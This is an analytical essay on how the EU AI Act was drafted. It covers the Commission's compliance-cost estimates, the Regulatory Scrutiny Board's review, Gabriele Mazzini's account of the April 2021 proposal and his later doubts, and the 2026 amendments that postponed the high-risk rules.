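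For AI systems that were not high-risk, the Commission chose codes of conduct over a label, even though half of the respondents had found a label useful. A label might be too costly for small companies, it would need technical standards for many different products, and buyers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. Industry would write the codes, and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce them, but a company that falsely claimed to follow one would commit an unfair commercial practice. The codes could include accessibility and environmental well-being, so companies could voluntarily adopt the parts of the Ethics Guidelines that did not become law.

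This choice addressed one of Hildebrandt's points, because the definition of AI was broad enough to include systems that follow fixed rules. It did not address her concern about accumulated small risks, and the Commission left liability to a separate initiative. The Commission also did not adopt the Stanford group's audits for low-risk systems. Even for most high-risk systems outside product safety law, such as recruitment software, developers would do the pre-sale check themselves. The Commission reasoned that AI was developing quickly and that few people yet had the expertise to audit it. The proposal therefore kept self-assessment from the Ethics Guidelines but added inspections and fines.

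The Commission accepted that some products might disappear. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer does not have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that in such a case the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business.

### The cost of one high-risk system

The cost estimates come from a study by a team of consultants that included Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. For each requirement, the method estimates the working hours it takes and multiplies them by the average hourly wage in the information and communication sector. The imaginary system costs €170,000 to develop. The percentages here follow from the Commission's amounts:

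| Cost to the developer | Amount | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 1.6% |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | 2.6% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 2.1% |
| Total for a developer starting from nothing | €10,780 | 6.3% |
| Total after deducting work it would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Outside review of the documentation, if required | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
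| Total with outside review | €9,000–14,500 | 5.3–8.5% |

The estimate depends heavily on the deduction of about a third, which was made because careful companies already test their systems and keep some records. The Commission put the remaining cost at "roughly 4-5%" of development cost, slightly higher than its own figures imply. Some developers would also have to pay for an audit of their quality management, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

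Two larger costs are not in the table. Accuracy and robustness would cost €10,733, but the Commission left that out because any serious developer has to make its product work anyway. Human oversight would cost €7,764 a year, which the user normally pays. A company that had done nothing about accuracy and also used the system itself would pay €29,277 in the first year, or 17% of the development cost, not counting any outside review.

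The percentage also depends on how much the system costs to build. If the €6,000 to €7,000 stayed the same for a €50,000 system, it would add 12% to 14% to the cost. Companies with fewer than ten employees generate an average of €69,000 of value added a year, so spending that amount on one high-risk system would take up about a tenth of it.

The Commission based its EU-wide cost estimate on a high forecast of €65 billion in AI investment in 2025. If the rules applied to all AI, compliance at 4% to 5% of that investment would cost about €3 billion. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million, plus around €100 million for outside checks. The 5% to 15% share was little more than a guess, since legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

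### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The main criticism of these figures at the time came from within the Commission. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the quality of impact assessments, and a department normally needs a positive opinion from the board before it can go ahead with a proposal. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two opinions on the AI law.

DG CONNECT submitted its draft on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion for three main reasons. The draft was unclear about how the law would fit with the planned liability rules. It dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content, and it did not explain why officials had discarded some alternatives. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the systems the law would regulate, or whether those costs could keep small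 companies out of the market. The Board also asked for a firm justification for banning the four practices the law would prohibit, and for more balanced use of the consultation, including minority views.

By November 2020 the officials had a preferred option that included four bans, but they had not yet properly set out the alternatives. They may still have considered the alternatives carefully, but at least part of the published comparison of options was written after they had made that choice.

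The department resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021, and the Board gave a positive second opinion, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements". The published version has a table of discarded alternatives, passages on the views of each group of respondents, and a timetable that puts the AI law before the liability rules.

The Board was still not satisfied with the cost estimates. It wrote that the assessment neither justified their level nor gave their sources, and it asked the department to explain where and why they differed from the consultants' study. In the published text, the Commission named the study's chapter on costs as its source and described the method. It also discussed measures to help small companies, such as lower fees for checks and free advice in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission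 could not value this help exactly but concluded that it would not fully offset the costs, which might deter some small companies from high-risk AI, depending on the competition in each market and on the technology.

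## Drafting the April 2021 proposal and how Mazzini has explained it since

### Two weeks at home

Mazzini told Brave that he shut himself in at home for about two weeks and worked out the structure of the whole law. Others in the Commission checked whether his concepts were sound before the drafting began. He shared the drafting with "a couple of other colleagues" and was responsible for keeping the parts consistent.

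Mazzini admitted he had many misconceptions about AI when he started. Engineers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, explained the technology to him. He later told Aurora Live that regulators need deep technical expertise of their own, which was "not obvious in our case, especially at the beginning".

He did not say when the two weeks were. DG CONNECT's draft impact assessment of November 2020 already had a preferred option with four bans, so the main structure probably existed by then. The remaining work was mainly to fit existing parts together, which makes two weeks more plausible for a law of 85 articles. The requirements for high-risk systems came from the Ethics Guidelines by way of the White Paper, the checks before sale came from EU product law, and the definition of AI came from the OECD.

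### What "architect and lead author" means

Mazzini (2025), in *EU AI Act*, the slides for a talk in Zurich, calls himself "Architect & Lead Author" of the proposal. The host of an event recorded in Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* introduced him as being "at the origins of the whole process". The biography in Ralph Bunche Institute's *How can we reach international consensus on AI regulation?*, an interview from March 2024, more modestly credits him with having "designed and co-drafted" the proposal, which fits his own account best.

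Other departments comment on a draft Commission proposal, and the commissioners adopt it together and answer for it politically, so it has no individual author in the usual sense. The person who leads the drafting has a lot of influence over the structure, definitions and wording, but does not necessarily choose the policy. Mazzini's choice of pronouns is weak evidence of such a division. He told Aurora Live that the need to grade the rules by risk was clear "to me since the beginning", but told Brave that "we" wanted to ban social scoring.

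All of these descriptions date from 2024 or later. Mazzini and Salvatore Scalzo, another Commission official, published an article closer to the events, in 2022, titled *The Proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act: Considerations around Some Key Concepts*. Mazzini recommended his articles to Brave's listeners as explanations of the law's basic concepts, so they are a better guide to its legal reasoning than to who wrote which parts.

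### From a two-part test to a list

Under the White Paper, an AI application was high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. The proposal replaced this test with two separate ways for a system to qualify as high-risk.

An AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already required an outside body to check. Tumour-detection software would normally qualify this way. A system was also high-risk if its use was among the 21 listed in an annex, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.

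The White Paper had left the status of credit scoring unclear, but the proposal listed it as high-risk. Sectors still mattered, because the Commission could add uses to the annex without a new law only if they fell within its eight areas.

Unlike the White Paper, the proposal also contained bans. It would have prohibited social scoring by public authorities, as well as AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their age or disability in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Mazzini gave Samila the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages children to behave badly. The proposal would also have banned police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except to search for victims and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes.

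In their early analysis, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the bans on manipulation were too narrow to prohibit much. Harm from manipulation often builds up gradually, and it is hard to attribute to one system.

The Commission added a transparency tier between high-risk and unregulated systems. The White Paper had already included a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The proposal applied this duty to chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes whether or not they were high-risk, so a high-risk system could fall under both sets of rules.

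Mazzini describes the proposal as "99% product legislation" with some rules for banned and limited-risk AI, which he considers simple except for those on biometric identification. Under EU product legislation, the law states requirements in general terms, for example that training data must be representative. Private standards bodies then write detailed technical standards, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that these bodies have little experience with fundamental rights. Agreeing on how much discrimination a recruitment system may produce is a different kind of decision from agreeing on how strong a lift cable must be.

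### The German risk pyramid

The Commission illustrated its approach with a pyramid that had bans at the top and unregulated systems at the bottom. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had published a similar pyramid with five levels in October 2019, which raises the question of whether the Commission based its pyramid on the German one.

The Commission knew about the German scheme, because it described it in the White Paper to show that member states were taking different approaches. The White Paper's own framework had only two levels, high-risk and everything else. When Aurora Live asked Mazzini where the risk-based framework came from, he did not mention the German scheme. He said that it made no sense to regulate every application, or to apply the same rules to all those that deserved regulation, "hence, the idea of a pyramid-like approach". He added that the number of levels was not "carved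 in stone".

The German influence is therefore plausible but undocumented. Others had also recommended grading by risk, including the expert group in June 2019 and the Stanford group in its reply to the White Paper, and officials could have derived a pyramid from any of these recommendations.

### A definition of AI for lawyers

The proposal had to define AI to establish which systems it covered. Mazzini told the Ralph Bunche Institute that this was one of the hardest questions, since even scientists do not agree on what AI is. The drafters started from the definition in the OECD's 2019 AI principles, because countries outside Europe had already accepted it.

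The OECD had defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The Commission made two main changes. It added "content" to the possible outputs, so that the definition would cover systems producing text or images. It also attached a list of techniques, because the OECD's wording was too loose for a binding law. The list covered machine learning, logic and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches, and software counted as AI only if its developers had used at least one of them. The Commission could update the list as the technology changed.

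Mazzini gave ChatGPT as an example of what "content" was meant to cover. He was speaking with hindsight, since ChatGPT came out more than a year and a half after the proposal. His point still holds because the proposal's rules on deepfakes already dealt with generated content.

His account of the list is harder to reconcile with the text. He said the aim was to leave out traditional programming and cover only systems complex enough to be difficult to trace. But the list included knowledge-based approaches, among them expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down, and "statistical approaches", which could describe much ordinary data analysis. The Council later narrowed the definition, and the final Act has no list of techniques.

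### Trust as a reason for binding law

Mazzini has most often explained the law in commercial terms. In an undated interview at the Web Summit, a technology conference, he told CGTN that the Commission had started with the idea that "ethical AI is good business", because people adopt technology they can trust. He told EY much the same after leaving the Commission. In April 2025 he told Spence that this had been the dominant thinking during the Act's development, and that the possibility of companies leaving Europe came up only in passing.

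The White Paper's "ecosystem of trust" rested on the same argument, so Mazzini did not invent this reason afterwards. But the proposal followed the argument only partly. In the impact assessment, the Commission had argued that people trust rules they can enforce more than voluntary promises, yet the proposal gave people no right to complain to an authority about an AI system that had harmed them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this gap. An applicant whom a recruitment system had unfairly rejected would have had to rely on older laws or hope that an authority decided to investigate. Parliament later secured a right to complain, so on Mazzini's theory at least one of Parliament's additions should have helped adoption.

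He now treats the theory as unproven. He told Spence that it was compelling and "might prove true", but that this depended on whether the obligations were proportionate.

### One market, one set of rules

In the summer of 2024 Mazzini told Samila that the Commission wanted harmonised rules so that AI products could circulate freely in the EU and companies would know what the law required. He had given Brave the example of a developer who would otherwise face different rules in Germany, France and Italy.

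The proposal's text supports him. In a response to the draft, the University of Aberdeen identified market integration as the proposal's main justification, set out in the second recital (one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons before the articles). The university was criticising this emphasis. It wanted a stronger human-centred approach and noted how much of the reasoning relied on the word "market".

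The evidence that the market was already divided was weaker. None of the national schemes that the White Paper cited obliged a company to do anything. The Commission was mostly trying to prevent conflicts between laws that did not yet exist, so the single-market argument was a forecast, much like the argument about trust. Acting early can be sensible, since it is easier to agree on one law before 27 member states have each passed their own.

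Uniform rules also have a drawback that Mazzini does not mention in these interviews. Where EU law fully harmonises a subject, member states may not add stricter rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the proposal might stop countries from regulating AI that it barely regulated itself. For example, if a national parliament tried to restrict workplace software that was not on the high-risk list, a company could argue that EU law did not allow the restriction.

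### Regulating uses rather than the technology

Mazzini has argued most consistently that the law should regulate what people do with AI instead of AI itself. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that spam filters and predictive maintenance software are AI but need no new rules. He used the same argument to defend a horizontal law, which applies across sectors. If the goal is to prevent discrimination, he asked, why regulate AI in education differently from AI in the workplace?

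The proposal mostly worked this way, because the duties depended on a system's "intended purpose". The exception was the definition of AI, which made the law's scope depend on the programming technique. Two recruitment programs could do the same damage, but only one might count as AI. Hildebrandt had made this objection to the White Paper, and the proposal's broad list of techniques reduced the problem without removing it. By August 2025, Mazzini listed "regulating a technology (or family of technologies)" among the challenges of an AI law, next to "use is what matters".

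An approach based on purpose is also hard to apply to a model that has no particular purpose. Mazzini told Brave that the proposal's definition covered generative AI but that the Commission had not foreseen specific rules for it. The manufacturer of the final product would be responsible for everything inside it, so it did not much matter where the components came from or whether they were open source.

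Although tidy, this conflicts with the Commission's own reasoning about recruitment software, where it had worried that employers would be responsible for a product they could not inspect. A small company that builds such software on someone else's language model is in the same position. That was a good argument for some rules on the models, even if one disagrees with the rules that Parliament and the Council eventually wrote.

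### Extinction risk

In March 2024, shortly after Parliament approved the Act, the Ralph Bunche Institute asked Mazzini whether AI might extinguish human life. He was "very skeptical" and said it was "something we have never really considered" in the process. The law came from concrete concerns, such as whether a medical device works safely or whether a bank's software discriminates between borrowers.

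Mazzini thought the scientists who had called for a halt to AI development deserved attention, although other scientists disagreed with them. He was more suspicious of industry leaders who had also raised the alarm and wanted tight controls such as licences, because these could form a "regulatory moat" that keeps competitors out. He also thought that talk of extinction made it harder to discuss actual risks and benefits.

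His statement is accurate for the 2021 proposal, since none of its bans, listed uses or requirements deals with people losing control of an advanced system. But that omission is little evidence of how large the risk is. Officials who sort AI by intended use are unlikely to come across a danger that arises from a model's general abilities, because nobody intends it.

The statement is too strong if applied to the later negotiations. Von der Leyen warned of extinction from AI in her 2023 State of the Union speech, and the final Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Mazzini acknowledged in the same interview that the subject had entered the debate with the newest models.

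### What he would do differently

Mazzini first publicly expressed doubts about the Act in the summer of 2024, around the time he left the Commission, when he told Samila he was not sure it had found the right balance for small companies. The description of SHIFT's podcast *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024) links his departure to his worries about the law's implementation and Europe's competitiveness.

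In March 2025 he told Spence that the Act was "perhaps too broad". In the second part of that interview, published on 1 April, he recommended "starting sector by sector". He also suggested that a few clear high-risk uses would have been more manageable, with authorities gaining experience gradually, and he wanted "real, courageous exemptions" for small and medium-sized companies. Starting sector by sector is a different remedy from limiting the high-risk uses, since a law with only a few such uses could still cover all sectors. Part of what he wanted was therefore a smaller version of his own design.

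He mixes these doubts with complaints about what happened to the text after April 2021. The table separates them:

| What Mazzini criticises | In the 2021 proposal | What Parliament and the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| One law for all sectors | Yes | Kept it |
| Too many high-risk uses | 21 listed uses, plus regulated products | Added more |
| No exemption for small companies | Yes, it offered only help such as lower fees | Added some help, but no exemption |
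| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools | No, mostly a duty to inform people | Added it, following Parliament's position |
| Ban on inferring race or beliefs from biometric data | No | Added it |
| Rules for general-purpose models | No | Added them after ChatGPT |
| No way to update the definition of AI | No, the Commission could update it | Removed that power |

The first three criticisms apply to his own draft, though he does not always present it that way. His slides from August 2025 list his "original objectives", including a limited scope and "less is more", and then describe how the law grew to 144 pages with more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission. The proposal did have fewer bans, four compared with nine in the current Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. But 21 high-risk uses and a dozen or more product laws were already a lot for a draft meant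 to be limited. Another of his objectives was to act on proper evidence, which the Commission's own impact assessment had found to be scarce.

Mazzini made his most drastic statement in an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post on European economic policy, quotes him: "I now have doubts about whether AI technology should be regulated at all". He wanted the EU to stop the Act and undo the parts that already applied, or change it substantially. He thought it would have been better to close specific legal gaps.

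Five months earlier he had told Spence that he still believed in the value of regulating AI. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because closing legal gaps is also regulation, and he had always opposed regulating the technology as such. But he had not asked for a halt in the interviews with Samila, Aurora Live or Spence. He may have changed his mind, or he may have felt freer to speak than in March 2024, when he still worked for the Commission.

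In the Swiss interview he put much of the blame on timing. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council settled its position, and he said that alarm and time pressure then led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. Silicon Continent accepts this for those rules but points out that the high-risk categories are older. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, also thinks the basic concepts were flawed from the start. He remembers Mazzini as a thoughtful official who used to stress how much existing law already applied to AI, and he finds it odd that the analysis behind the proposal covered so little of it. Silicon Continent and Erixon have the stronger argument, because the Commission made these choices in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared.

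### A reply for the horizontal law

In 2025, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, admitted in GZERO's *Europe’s AI Act* that "we wanted to be first with a flashy AI law" and that there were growing pains, but he insisted that the law was designed to evolve.

Recruitment software offers a stronger defence of a horizontal law, because it does not belong to one sector. Hospitals, banks and supermarkets all use it, so a law for each of them would repeat the same rules, while a single law on recruitment software would already be horizontal. Sectoral laws make more sense for products such as medical devices and cars, where expert authorities exist, and the proposal did use those authorities.

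Exempting small companies also fits poorly with Mazzini's view that the rules should depend on how a system is used. A five-person company can write a program that sorts job applications for thousands of employers, and the company's size makes no difference to the applicants who are rejected. Mazzini concedes that small companies can build harmful systems. His stronger argument is that if only large companies can afford to comply with a rule, they will take over the market.

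### The 2026 changes

The EU has since changed the high-risk rules, mostly by postponing them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for the rules on listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules on regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI. This problem stems from the proposal's reliance on product legislation.

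The omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. For machinery, the AI requirements will move into the EU's machinery rules, a small step towards the sectoral approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only gained time. Small companies received a simplified form for their technical documentation, but not the exemption Mazzini had wanted.
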